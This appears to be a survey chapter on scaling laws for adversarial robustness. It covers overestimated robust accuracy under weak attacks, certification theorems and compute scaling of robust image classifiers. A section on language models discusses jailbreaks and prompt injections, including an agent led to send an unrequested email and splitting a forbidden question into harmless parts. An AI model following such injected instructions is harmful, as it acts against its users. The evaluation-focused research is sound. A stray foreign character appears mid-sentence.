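Robust accuracy looks high when the attack used to measure it is weak. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while a capable attacker may find one directly. They call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, while the attacker needs only one that does. Herley and van Oorschot make the same point about security in general, arguing that a failure shows that a system is insecure but no observation shows that it is secure.

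The way a tester combines results can also make a model look more robust than it is. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on 40 out of 100 images, with no overlap. A tester who reports each attack separately will report a robust accuracy of 60%. If an image counts as robust only when neither attack fools the model on it, the figure is 20%. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting image by image for this reason, and AutoAttack does so.

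Selection makes the problem worse. If a researcher tries thirty versions of a defence against one attack and publishes the best, that version will probably be above average both in robustness and in how badly it happens to confuse that attack. Only the extra robustness will hold up against a better attack. Training can produce the same effect without a researcher choosing among versions. The combined thermometer model, for instance, was trained against the same weak attack that its designers later used to test it.

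Overestimates of robustness are worse for a fitted law than ordinary noise, which scatters points around a curve that more data will reveal. Overestimates all lie on one side of the truth, and they tend to be largest for the models whose designers worked hardest to pass the test, so more data from the same test would only make a researcher more confident in the wrong curve.

### Language models and the loss of a clear target

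*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported that stronger adaptive attacks bypassed language models' defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (hostile instructions placed in material that a model reads). Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Position* that most language models could still produce harmful text under attack.

The rest of that paper's title is "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress". Rando and colleagues observe that small changes to images were meant to be a toy problem, one that researchers have largely failed to solve after a decade. They argue that with large language models (LLMs) the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate.

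The first difficulty in defining a jailbreak attack is deciding which prompts to allow. With images, researchers limit the change to each pixel so that the correct label stays the same. Jailbreaks have no equivalent limit, because the model is supposed never to produce certain text, whatever the prompt, so there is no natural reason to rule any prompt out. Researchers therefore almost always let the attacker write anything. Some also let the attacker retrain the model or delete parts of it, which would be pointless with an image classifier, since anyone who can retrain a classifier can make it inaccurate.

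Even with no limit on prompts, it is unclear which successes should count. If an attacker pastes in a harmful passage and prompts the model to repeat it, the model may comply, but nobody learns anything from the reply. Rando and colleagues see no general standard for separating such cases from real successes. "Harmful" also has no formal definition. Early studies searched replies for particular phrases. Most now use another language model to classify replies, so what counts as harmful depends on that model's output.

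A problem can have one of these difficulties without the other. In a prompt injection, the attacker's aim is often concrete, such as getting an AI agent to send an email that its user never asked for. A tester can check whether the agent sent the email without having to judge harm, but the attacker can write anything, so the set of attacks is still unbounded. In machine unlearning, developers try to remove something from a trained model, and the difficulty is that the goal can be unclear. When the aim was to remove the influence of one training example, researchers could define success exactly and found exact solutions. Now the aim may be to remove everything a model knows about Harry Potter, which is harder to define because a model can learn this from reviews and encyclopedia articles as well as from the books.

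The problems are harder to solve for language models partly because text is discrete. Words can't be changed by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can, so gradients help much less with prompts than with images. Rando and colleagues report that people still find worse failures by hand than automatic searches do, whereas with images the automatic searches found worse ones. An attack success rate obtained by human experts depends on who the experts were and how long they worked, so a second laboratory can't easily repeat the measurement.

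Adversarial training on images and certified defences both rely on a known set of permitted changes. Language models have no such set, so developers mostly train them on known attacks or add filters around them. Rando and colleagues find it unsurprising that the first tests of some of these defences overestimated how well they worked.

### Judges and silent updates

Even people struggle to judge harm, since someone without expert knowledge can't easily tell whether dangerous instructions would work. Model judges do worse than people, according to Rando and colleagues, and many set-ups count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even when the text is harmless. An attacker may also fool the judge. And if a defence contains a filter similar to the judge, the two will tend to miss the same things, so the defence gets a near-perfect score without being safe.

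Even a small, constant error by the judge is enough to distort a law. Suppose that a judge wrongly counts 5% of failed attacks as successes, and that the true attack success rates of three models are 20%, 5% and 1%. The judge will report 24%, 9.75% and 5.95%. From the first model to the third, the true rate falls by a factor of 20, but the reported rate falls by a factor of only about 4. Anyone who fits a curve to the reported rates will find what looks like an irreducible error near 5% but is caused by the judge's mistakes.

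Making a model useless is also an easy way to get a low attack success rate, since a model that refuses every request never produces harmful text. A tester therefore has to measure usefulness too. For an image classifier, that means measuring accuracy on one test set. But people use language models for an open-ended range of tasks, and Rando and colleagues think any measure of usefulness will depend on the user and the context.

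Finally, the object of study keeps changing. Many of the most important models are available only through an interface, and the companies that run them update them without announcing it, sometimes in response to newly published attacks. Testers may also be attacking several filters along with the model, without knowing which part stopped them. If a researcher measures the success rate after ten attempts in March and after a thousand in April, the two results may come from different systems.

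### The other side, as Rando and colleagues give it

Rando and colleagues discuss four views that oppose their own. The most sympathetic is that research has become messier because it finally deals with real security. On this view, the limit on pixel changes was always artificial, and researchers could set similar limits for language models, such as requiring jailbreaks to use a prefix of fixed length or change only part of a sentence, but have mostly chosen not to. This explains quite well why clear results are lacking, although it doesn't provide any.

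Others argue that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a language model need only avoid certain outputs, whereas a classifier must label guacamole as "guacamole" and never give a cat that label. Rando and colleagues answer that the same knowledge can be expressed in many ways, and that an attacker can split a forbidden question into several harmless ones. Some researchers hope to detect bad behaviour from a model's internal activity, but later attacks got past similar detectors for adversarial images.

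Companies may also consider it enough to make failures rare by surrounding a model with filters and keeping the details secret. Rando and colleagues accept that this has protected users, but they worry that outsiders can't test a system they can't see, and that keeping researchers out has led to serious breaches in other parts of computer security.

Rando and colleagues also consider the view that progress is already happening because newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this may be generally true and that average-case safety may be improving, but they say that worst-case security has barely improved and that poor evaluation makes improvement hard to judge. This criticism doesn't rule out a law for the average case, which a company could use to predict how often ordinary misuse will succeed.

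### What a law could still claim

Someone who accepts these arguments can still try to state a law in terms of attacker effort. Such a law would give the success rate after a given number of attempts or amount of compute, so nobody would have to prove that no attack works. It would also limit the attacker even though the number of possible prompts is unlimited, because a person with a thousand attempts can submit only a thousand prompts.

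Passwords show the力 value and limits of this approach. JASON notes that the original passwords of the Unix operating system allowed about 2^53 possibilities. The time needed to try them all is that number divided by the guesses per second, and this law is exact. By 2010 one processor core could make about 32 million guesses a second, so a thousand cores needed about three days. The law still held, but faster guessing had made the passwords useless. An adaptive attacker, who tries likely passwords first, also does much better than the law predicts, because a better method achieves more with each unit of effort.

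Athalye and colleagues object to measuring robustness by the effort an attack takes. If an attack takes one second on one model and ten seconds on another, they say, the second model is no more robust. They are right about a factor of ten, but a factor of a trillion would be useful, and cryptographers rely on factors at least that large. So the reply based on effort is somewhat convincing if effort rises steeply as defences improve, but barely convincing if it rises slowly.

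Standard test suites answer another part of the objection, the complaint about evaluation. For images, AutoAttack and RobustBench have dealt with most of it by making results comparable, but they don't deal with adaptation. Carlini and colleagues point out that people tuned every existing attack on existing defences, so a fixed suite may fail against a new defence. Talluri cites a later attack by Guo and others that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models, though that count doesn't show whether a fitted exponent would hold under the new attack. Suites also cover a narrow range of attacks. Dai and others tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, and Talluri reports that accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing even where average accuracy had improved.

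A law may still hold within a declared threat model, which answers most of the argument. For a given model, a given image and a fixed limit on how much the image may be changed, the highest loss in the min-max formula is a definite number that a cleverer attack can approach but not alter. Within the limit, then, researchers face Wiener's Augustinian devil after all. Carlini and colleagues likewise argue that an attacker who exceeds the declared limit may learn something valuable but has not broken the defence.

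Declaring a threat model does not make the measurement of robustness accurate, however. Athalye and colleagues broke the 2018 defences within the threat models that their designers had declared, and Tramèr and colleagues kept to the same rule. A law about the true worst case could be stable while the published version, fitted to what known attacks can find, kept changing. Real attackers can also ignore the declared threat model. JASON credit the rigour of cryptography to its practice of stating exactly what power the adversary has, but Herley and van Oorschot describe how attackers broke encryption schemes that had security proofs by measuring small differences in timing, which the proofs had left out.

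For language models, few researchers have specified a threat model narrow enough for this reply to apply. Rando and colleagues want researchers seeking scientific understanding to work on formal, well-defined sub-problems, as others once did with limits on pixel changes. Someone proposing a law of jailbreaks would need to fix a set of permitted prompts, a test of success that doesn't depend on a particular judge, and a version of the model that doesn't change while it is being attacked.

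## The case for mathematical theorems over fitted curves

A better attack can lower any robust accuracy measured with older attacks, but a proof covers every attack within the stated limit, including those not yet invented. For this reason, *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) presents proofs as a way out of the cycle in which new attacks break defenses and new defenses replace them.

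Some theorems apply to all models and give the minimum number of parameters or amount of training data that robustness requires. Others certify that a particular model gives a stable answer on a particular image. The general theorems, the best known of which is called a law, look more like laws of nature.

### A universal law of robustness

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a theorem about a model's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the output can change relative to a change in the input. If the constant is 4, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.4. A function with a small constant is smooth, so it is hard to push its output across a decision boundary with a small change to the input.

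Suppose a model with p parameters fits n training examples, each a list of d numbers, and that its average squared error is lower than the noise in the labels by an amount τ. Then with high probability, and up to a constant and a logarithmic factor,

```
Lipschitz constant  ≥  τ · √(nd / p)
```

A model needs about n parameters to fit n examples, but about nd to fit them smoothly, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. Ignoring constants, √(nd/p), where p is the number of parameters, is 12.4 for a model with one million parameters, 3.9 for one with 10 million, and 1 for one with 154 million.

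The theorem assumes that the labels contain some randomness, that small changes to the parameters change the function only slightly, and that the parameters are not extremely large. It also assumes that the inputs are isoperimetric, which roughly means that any smooth function of a random input stays close to its average. A round Gaussian cloud (the bell curve in many dimensions) has this property, and the inputs may also be a mixture of many such clouds.

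The proof has three steps, here without the constants:

1. Part of each label is noise. A model whose error is below the noise level must have matched some of that noise, so its outputs must correlate with it by about τ.
2. Take one function, fixed before anyone has seen the data. Isoperimetry keeps its outputs within about Lip/√d of their average, where Lip is its Lipschitz constant. Over n examples, its chance correlation with the noise is therefore only about Lip/√(nd), and the probability that it reaches τ is about exp(−τ²nd/Lip²).
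3. Nearby parameter values give nearly the same function, so a class with p parameters amounts to a list of about exp(p) functions. The probability that any of them matches the noise is at most exp(p − τ²nd/Lip²), which is tiny unless Lip is at least about τ√(nd/p).

The law is called universal because none of these steps refers to neural networks or how they are trained. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends it to classifiers, which again need about nd parameters. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on parameter size for two-layer networks with the common ReLU activation. The limit is necessary for three-layer networks, because Bubeck and Sellke found some with huge weights that break the law.

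Bubeck (2021) announced the result in a Twitter thread and predicted that good robustness on ImageNet would need at least 100 billion parameters, a figure he said readers could get by squinting "like a physicist". ImageNet's usual training set has about 1.28 million images of 150,528 numbers each, so nd is about 190 billion, and the prediction is roughly nd. But he called the interpretation of the law "fairly speculative". When asked, he said the steepest slope is a tractable proxy for adversarial robustness, not the right measure of it. The law is false for the average slope, so a model could satisfy it by being steep in a few places that matter little.

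### The data that robustness needs

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues analyse how many training examples robustness requires. In their model, the data form two Gaussian clouds, one for each class, centred on opposite points θ and −θ. According to Prach and Lampert's summary in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), one training example can be enough for an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs on the order of ε²√d/log d examples, where d is the number of coordinates and ε is the most an attacker may change each one.

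An invented case shows what the extra examples are used for. Suppose d is 3,072, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 3. The classifier keeps one training example from the first class as a template. It multiplies a new input by the template, coordinate by coordinate, adds up the products, and assigns the input to the first class if the sum is positive. For inputs from that class, the sum averages about 3,070 and typically varies by about 530, so mistakes are extremely rare.

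If an attacker can move each coordinate by 0.5, the best attack moves every coordinate against the template. When the template is a single training example, this lowers the sum by about 3,900, and accuracy falls below 10%. When the template is the average of ten training examples, the same attack lowers the sum by only about 1,750, the sum varies by about 230, and almost every answer stays correct. The attack exploits noise in the template, which averaging reduces.

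The gap can be far larger. Prach and Lampert construct a problem in which each input has many coordinates equal to +1 or −1, plus one very small coordinate whose sign gives the label. The large coordinates also determine the label, but by an arbitrary rule that a learner can only memorise case by case. Any learner can get every label right using the small coordinate, but an attacker can erase it with a tiny change. For 50,000 training examples, they use 22 large coordinates, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The examples cover at most 1.2% of these, so average robust accuracy stays below 51%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

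This answers part of an argument by Mangal and colleagues, who build on earlier proofs that accuracy, robustness and efficient certification do not conflict in principle if inputs with different labels are far enough apart. But even if a good classifier exists, it may not be possible to learn it from the available data.

### Data on which no classifier is safe

For some kinds of data, theorists have proved that adversarial examples are unavoidable however much data anyone collects. These proofs rely on concentration of measure: in many dimensions, almost all of a distribution lies close to any region that holds a noticeable share of it. Dohmatob (2019), in *Limits on Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, gives the inequality for a Gaussian cloud with standard deviation 1 in every direction. If a region holds a share μ of the cloud, then

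```
share within distance r of the region  ≥  1 − exp( −(r − √(2 ln(1/μ)))² / 2 )
```

whenever r is greater than √(2 ln(1/μ)).

Suppose the cloud is one class of inputs and the region is the 1% of them that a classifier gets wrong. The formula then puts 99% of the inputs within r = 6.1 of an error. In 3,072 dimensions a typical point lies about 55 from the centre, so a change of 11% of that length is enough to turn 99% of the inputs into errors. Reducing the error rate to one in a million raises the distance only to 8.3, or 15% of the typical length. Adding dimensions makes the required change a smaller fraction of the typical length, because typical points move away from the centre while the distance to an error stays the same.

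*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer et al., 2018) proves a result of this kind for the task of telling two concentric spheres apart. If a classifier errs on a small fixed fraction of one sphere, the typical distance to an error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi et al., 2018) proves similar limits for data on a sphere or in a cube, if the classes are not packed too tightly into small regions. Dohmatob's approach covers other distributions for which an inequality like the one above holds.

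### Whether real images fit the assumptions

Prach and Lampert argue informally that robust classifiers must exist for most images of interest, because human vision is both accurate and largely unaffected by small changes.

Their measurements of CIFAR-10 also provide more direct evidence. They found the principal components of the images, which are the directions in which the images vary most. In a round cloud, any 16 of the 3,072 directions would hold 0.5% of the variance. In CIFAR-10, the top 16 hold about 72%, so at least one of them holds 4.5% or more. Stretching a Gaussian cloud to match increases the distance of 6.1 in the example above to at least 1.3 times the typical distance from the centre. The inequality then shows only the obvious fact that an attacker can cause an error by replacing the whole image.

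The same stretching weakens the universal law. In a cloud of this shape, the d in the formula shrinks to an effective dimension of at most 22. Prach and Lampert estimated a similar "intrinsic dimension", about 28, by measuring how quickly the distance from a test image to its nearest training image falls as the training set grows. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the assumption of isoperimetry, and d then disappears from the formula.

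| Assumption about CIFAR-10 images | Parameters at which the square root falls to 1 |
|---|---|
| Isoperimetric in all 3,072 dimensions | 154 million |
| Effective dimension of 28 | 1.4 million |
| One Gaussian cloud, stretched to match the images | at most 1.1 million |
| Bounded, with no isoperimetry | 50,000 |

The threshold thus varies by a factor of about 3,000 depending on the assumption. The middle rows are rough and may be too low, because the law allows a mixture of many clouds, and each small cluster of similar images may be rounder than the whole collection.

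The constants matter even more. Peter (2026) proves in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* that the law also holds for some data with heavier tails than a Gaussian, and gives the constant as 1/512. Even if the labels are completely random and the model fits them perfectly (τ = 1), the proven minimum for a model with 10 million parameters is below 0.008 instead of 3.9. It exceeds 1 only for models with fewer than about 590 parameters. Real labels lower this minimum further. If 1% of two-class labels are wrong at random, τ is at most 0.04.

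Proofs often loosen a bound by a large factor for convenience, so the true minimum may be much higher. But that makes the figures of 3.9 and 154 million a conjecture suggested by the theorem, and testing it requires experiments. Meeting the minimum also doesn't guarantee robustness. Peter cites work by Bombari and others in which one kind of model, called random features, stays fragile no matter how many parameters it has.

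### Certificates for one model

A certificate avoids most of these assumptions because it concerns one trained model and one input. Most certificates limit the length of the attacker's change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a classifier's scores have a known Lipschitz constant, the certificate takes one line:

```
certified radius  =  (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · Lipschitz constant)
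```

No change shorter than this radius can alter the label, but the network's Lipschitz constant is hard to determine. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid upper bound, but for ordinary networks it is so large that the certificates are useless. Designers therefore build networks in which every layer has a constant of at most 1. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) compare such a network with an ordinary one on the same CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network's top score led by 10.2 points, but a change of about 0.07 was enough to erase that lead. The network with constrained layers had a certified radius of about 0.24.

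Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed a method that works for any classifier, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the label with the most votes. If the top label would win a share pA of the votes and the runner-up a share pB, the radius is

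```
R  =  (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )
```

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching point on the standard bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, R is 0.64. A vote of 99% to 1% raises it to 1.16.

The method works because an attacker who shifts the image also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote cannot change much, however erratic the underlying classifier is. Brau and colleagues show that this is another form of the Lipschitz argument, because Φ⁻¹ of a label's vote share has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ.

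The vote shares can only be estimated by sampling, so the certificate has a small probability of error. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that pA is above about 99.993%, which caps R at about 3.8σ. A larger σ raises the cap but hides more of the image. Researchers have tried to clean the noisy copies with diffusion models, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) raised certified accuracy on handwritten digits at radius 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0% this way. But *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) still describes smoothing as certifying only small attacks and lowering ordinary accuracy.

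### How certified accuracy grows

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. Prach and Lampert trained networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 on subsets of CIFAR-10 and measured certified accuracy at radius 36/255, or about 0.14. Each doubling of the training data added about five percentage points. Across three datasets, the results plotted against the logarithm of the amount of data formed an S-shaped curve, flat near chance, straight in the middle and flat again near 100%. Longer training without more data helped much less.

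The straight part of the curve may arise because a classifier is more robust on a test image when a similar training image lies nearby. With an intrinsic dimension of 28, doubling the data shortens the distance to the nearest training image by only about 2.4%. Over the range of real dataset sizes, this distance falls almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of images. It would take about 10^31 images to bring the nearest neighbour within a distance of about 1. The explanation is plausible, but it does not predict the five points.

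The gains also shrink sooner than the line predicts. Prach and Lampert's own network reached about 62% on the full 50,000 images. Adding a million generated images means 4.4 more doublings, which at five points each would give 84%. The best comparable network at the time, which had a better design and used a million generated images, reached 78.1%. It had scored 69.8% without them, so the extra images added about eight points instead of 22. This may be because generated images help less than real ones.

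*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reported the best results to that point for certificates that hold with certainty. Its largest network has two billion parameters, whereas most earlier networks of this type had fewer than 250 million.

| Data | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% at 36/255 |
| CIFAR-10 with generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% at 36/255 |
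| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% at 36/255 |
| ImageNet, trained for a larger radius | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% at 1 |

On 400 of the ImageNet classes, widening a 32-layer network in four steps raised its certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 24.5%, 26.2%, 28.2% and 30.0%. Each step roughly doubled the number of parameters and added about 1.8 points. Making the network deeper stopped helping after 64 layers.

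On CIFAR-10 without generated images, Hu and colleagues found that further enlarging the network raised ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy. Their 256-million-parameter network already had more parameters than the 154 million that the universal law suggests. The law concerns fitting the training data smoothly, which was not the obstacle here. Prach and Lampert trained smooth networks that fitted the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly and robustly, yet did much worse on new images.

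### What a guarantee leaves out

A certified radius of 36/255 covers a change of 8/255 to at most 20 of an image's 3,072 colour values. The usual threat model lets the attacker change all of them by that much, which allows a perturbation of length up to 1.74, about 12 times the certified radius. The certified figures are therefore not directly comparable with the robust accuracies on RobustBench for that threat model.

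Real attackers don't have to keep their changes small, and Mangal and colleagues note that attackers also rarely control every pixel. Like Carlini and colleagues, they defend robustness within such limits as a minimum requirement, so a certificate addresses only a small part of a real system's security. A certificate also does not show that the model's answer is right. Brau and colleagues stress that if a model is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong for every similar image.

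Certification software can fail even when the theorem behind it is sound. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and others, who found exploitable flaws in a published program. In one demonstration, the program certified a model as robust on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, but an even larger share had adversarial examples within the certified radius. One general weakness is that a common method for estimating Lipschitz constants approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, the estimate is too small and the certified radius is too large.

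Proofs offer much less for language models. Attention, the operation at the centre of a transformer, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its standard form, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of image networks. Some researchers have certified text classifiers against a limited number of edits to the input, but such certificates would not cover most jailbreaks, which are rarely small edits of harmless prompts.

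A new attack can undermine any curve fitted to attack results. Where certificates exist, a curve can instead be fitted to certified accuracy, which no new attack can lower if it was computed correctly. That curve can still bend when the data or the design changes, as happened with the gains from generated images. It may also reflect the quality of the certificates more than the robustness of the models, since a better certification method can raise certified accuracy without any change to the model.

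## Whether robust image classifiers improve along a predictable curve

A predictive law of robustness is most likely to be found for image classifiers, because researchers have worked for years on the same dataset (CIFAR-10) with the same limit on how much an attacker can change each pixel (8/255), and AutoAttack makes their results comparable. Measured with AutoAttack, the best robust accuracy rose from 44%, for the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017, to 71% in 2023. The best models also became very large and expensive to train. If the gains follow a curve, a laboratory could estimate the cost of the next percentage point before training a model to reach it.

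### A power law that is almost flat

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 models on CIFAR-10 to find out how far compute alone would go. They varied the size of the network (36 million to 266 million parameters), the loss, the number of steps in the training attack and the length of training, among other things. Some models also trained on a million extra images from an image generator. They then sorted the runs into 19 bands by compute, took the most robust model in each band, and fitted the power law

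```
accuracy  =  C · FLOPs^α
```

The exponent α was 0.01, so ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023, which raises a model from 60% to 61.4%. At this rate, going from 60% to 71% would take about 20 million times the compute. That factor is very rough because the published exponent has only two decimals, but even an exponent of 0.015 would make it about 75,000. Electricity use and carbon emissions rose almost in proportion to compute.

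The law accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the best accuracies (R² = 0.76) over a hundredfold range of compute. Debenedetti and colleagues also tried to reproduce another group's result of 63.58% on AutoAttack for a large network. They rebuilt the set-up from the paper and its code, checked it carefully, and got 59.92%. Under their law, closing that 3.7-point gap would take nearly 400 times the compute. Some unidentified difference in code or settings, which the law doesn't account for, therefore had a larger effect than the whole range of compute they studied. They also ran each configuration only once, so they could not give confidence intervals.

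They had more success when they gave a statistical model the whole training recipe instead of the compute alone. Fitted to 70% of the runs, the model closely predicted the robust accuracy of the rest. All the runs came from the same grid of settings, so it only had to interpolate, which is much easier than extrapolating. The fit did show that the generated images, the choice of loss and the number of parameters mattered most. Models trained on generated images also gained more from extra compute. This suggests that the exponent of 0.01 describes what happens when compute grows but the supply of new images doesn't.

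### What a bend in the curve buys

The relation may also have the wrong shape. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a curve that joins several power laws with smooth bends, a form they borrowed from astrophysics:

```
y  =  a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁·f₁) · (the same factor for each further bend)
```

With no bends, this formula is the power law with a floor, which has three constants. Each bend adds three more, for its position (d), the change in slope (c) and its sharpness (f). Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that with enough bends the formula can fit any smooth curve, so the only meaningful test is how well it predicts results beyond the range of the data it was fitted to.

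Caballero and colleagues list adversarial robustness among the many things their curve extrapolates accurately, but their evidence is a single plot of error under a 20-step PGD attack against the compute a network needs to process one image. The data come from Xie and Yuille's *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019), for which they adversarially trained ImageNet networks as deep as 638 layers. Going from 152 layers to 338 raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points, but raised the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks by only 0.5. Caballero and colleagues did not fit a simpler curve to these points, so the plot doesn't show whether the bend in their curve was needed.

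Caballero and colleagues compared the broken law with other forms on a benchmark of image tasks without attackers. It extrapolated best on 69% of the tasks, and the runner-up did on 14%. In one ImageNet case, its error was about a nineteenth that of a power law with a floor, but in one case from another dataset, Caltech101, a plain power law did more than twice as well as the broken one. Caballero and colleagues suspect that the failures happen when the data stop near a bend and there are too few points to tell the bend from noise. Studies of robustness are likely to have this problem because adversarial training takes a lot of compute.

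Caballero and colleagues also tested how far the data must extend to predict performance beyond a sharp bend in the curve. A small model learning four-digit addition starts to improve much faster at about 415 training examples. To predict the rest of its progress, they needed some runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation with no noise, they needed runs with 415. The extra constants can therefore describe a sharp bend once the data have reached it, but they can't be used to predict one further along. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) also treats extrapolations from such curves as inherently uncertain.

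*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the approach to several quantities at once. It reports considerably better extrapolation than a simple sum of one power law for model size, another for data, and a floor. The most thorough study of robust classifiers so far is based on that simple sum.

### A formula for size, data and data quality

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million parameters. The training images came from seven generator settings, which produced images of different quality. Four settings supplied up to 100 million images each, and the other three up to 30 million each. Models saw nearly every image only once, so a larger dataset meant more new images. They trained more than 230 combinations of model and dataset.

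They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. Lower is better, and 0 means that the measure finds no difference. Their settings ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. Image quality enters the formula through the last two terms:

```
L   =  A/N^α  +  B'/D^β  +  E'

B'  =  B · (1 + FID)^ζ          E'  =  E · (1 + FID)^ε

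A = 6.69   B = 9.89   E = 0.48   α = 0.24   β = 0.23   ζ = −0.28   ε = 0.16
```

Lower-quality training images raise the irreducible loss E', from 0.48 at an FID of 0 to 0.56 at 1.65 and 0.74 at 14.26. They also lower B', so adding more of them helps less.

The loss L combines ordinary performance with performance under a 40-step PGD attack, so the formula doesn't predict robust accuracy directly. Bartoldson and colleagues convert one into the other with a straight line, fitted to their own models (R² = 0.98):

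```
robust accuracy  =  125.75%  −  74.96% · L
```

Accuracy on AutoAttack tends to be about a point lower than the result.

They first fitted A, B, E, α and β to models trained on images from the best generator, then held these fixed and fitted ζ and ε to models from three other settings. They left out models with fewer than 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million good images, because the smallest networks did worse on large datasets than the formula predicts. This removed 12 of the 40 runs for fitting the first five constants. Putting the runs back changed the constants only slightly (E became 0.49, for example), but the formula still fits those small networks poorly. It adds the effects of size and data separately, and a very small network apparently can't make full use of a very large dataset.

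### Ten times more compute

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because the trainer has to attack every image first. An ordinary training step takes about three times as much compute as running the network forward once, and a step with a ten-step attack takes 27 times as much. For these networks, training takes about 7,822·N·D FLOPs in total, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger network (N) means fewer images (D).

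The formula gives the best split. At the optimum, a small percentage increase in N must reduce the loss by as much as the same percentage increase in D, which requires α·A/N^α = β·B'/D^β. Solving for N and D gives

```
N  ∝  FLOPs^(β/(α+β))  =  FLOPs^0.48
D  ∝  FLOPs^(α/(α+β))  =  FLOPs^0.52
```

With ten times more compute, the best network has about 3.0 times as many parameters (10^0.48) and trains on about 3.3 times as many images (10^0.52). Earlier researchers found a similar near-even split for language models.

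The exponents depend on image quality. In a separate fit to the worst images, they were 0.73 for parameters and 0.27 for images, so ten times the compute would call for 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as many images. The exponents are therefore specific to a recipe and its image generator, and a better generator changes them.

### Predictions that came true

The formula predicted losses well even for the harder of the two generator settings held out of the fit, which had an FID of 14.26, about twice that of the worst images in the fit. Bartoldson and colleagues needed a formula with eight constants for the images with an FID of 35.54.

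The formula also implied that the previous record holder on AutoAttack, a network with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images. It scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the old record holder. They had left networks this small, trained on this much data, out of the fit, so the formula's recommendation held up somewhat outside the range it came from.

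The largest run, with 366 million parameters and 500 million training samples, reached 73.71% on AutoAttack. It used nearly six times as much compute as any run in the fit. Given its size and data, and the FID of the best generator, the formula predicts a loss of about 0.70, which corresponds to 73.7% under PGD or a little under 73% on AutoAttack. The prediction is about a point too low, and rounding in the published constants could cause an error of roughly that size. The run also mixed one real image with every seven generated ones, which probably helped.

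A factor of six is a short extrapolation on a curve this flat. A correct prediction over that range is evidence that the slope hadn't changed yet, but it provides little evidence about where the curve ends.

### The plateau near 90%

The table shows the figures that the published constants imply for the PGD attack when a trainer splits compute optimally.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Best generator in the study (FID 1.65) | Perfect generated images (FID 0) |
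|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 70% | 74% |
| 10^21 | 73% | 78% |
| 10^22 | 76% | 81% |
| 10^25 | 80% | 86% |
| 10^30 | 83% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 90% |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 24% of the reducible loss. Between 10^20 and 10^21 FLOPs, this is a gain of about three points, more than twice what Debenedetti and colleagues found. The two results are compatible because Debenedetti's group never used more than a million generated images, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues increased the amount of data along with the size of the network.

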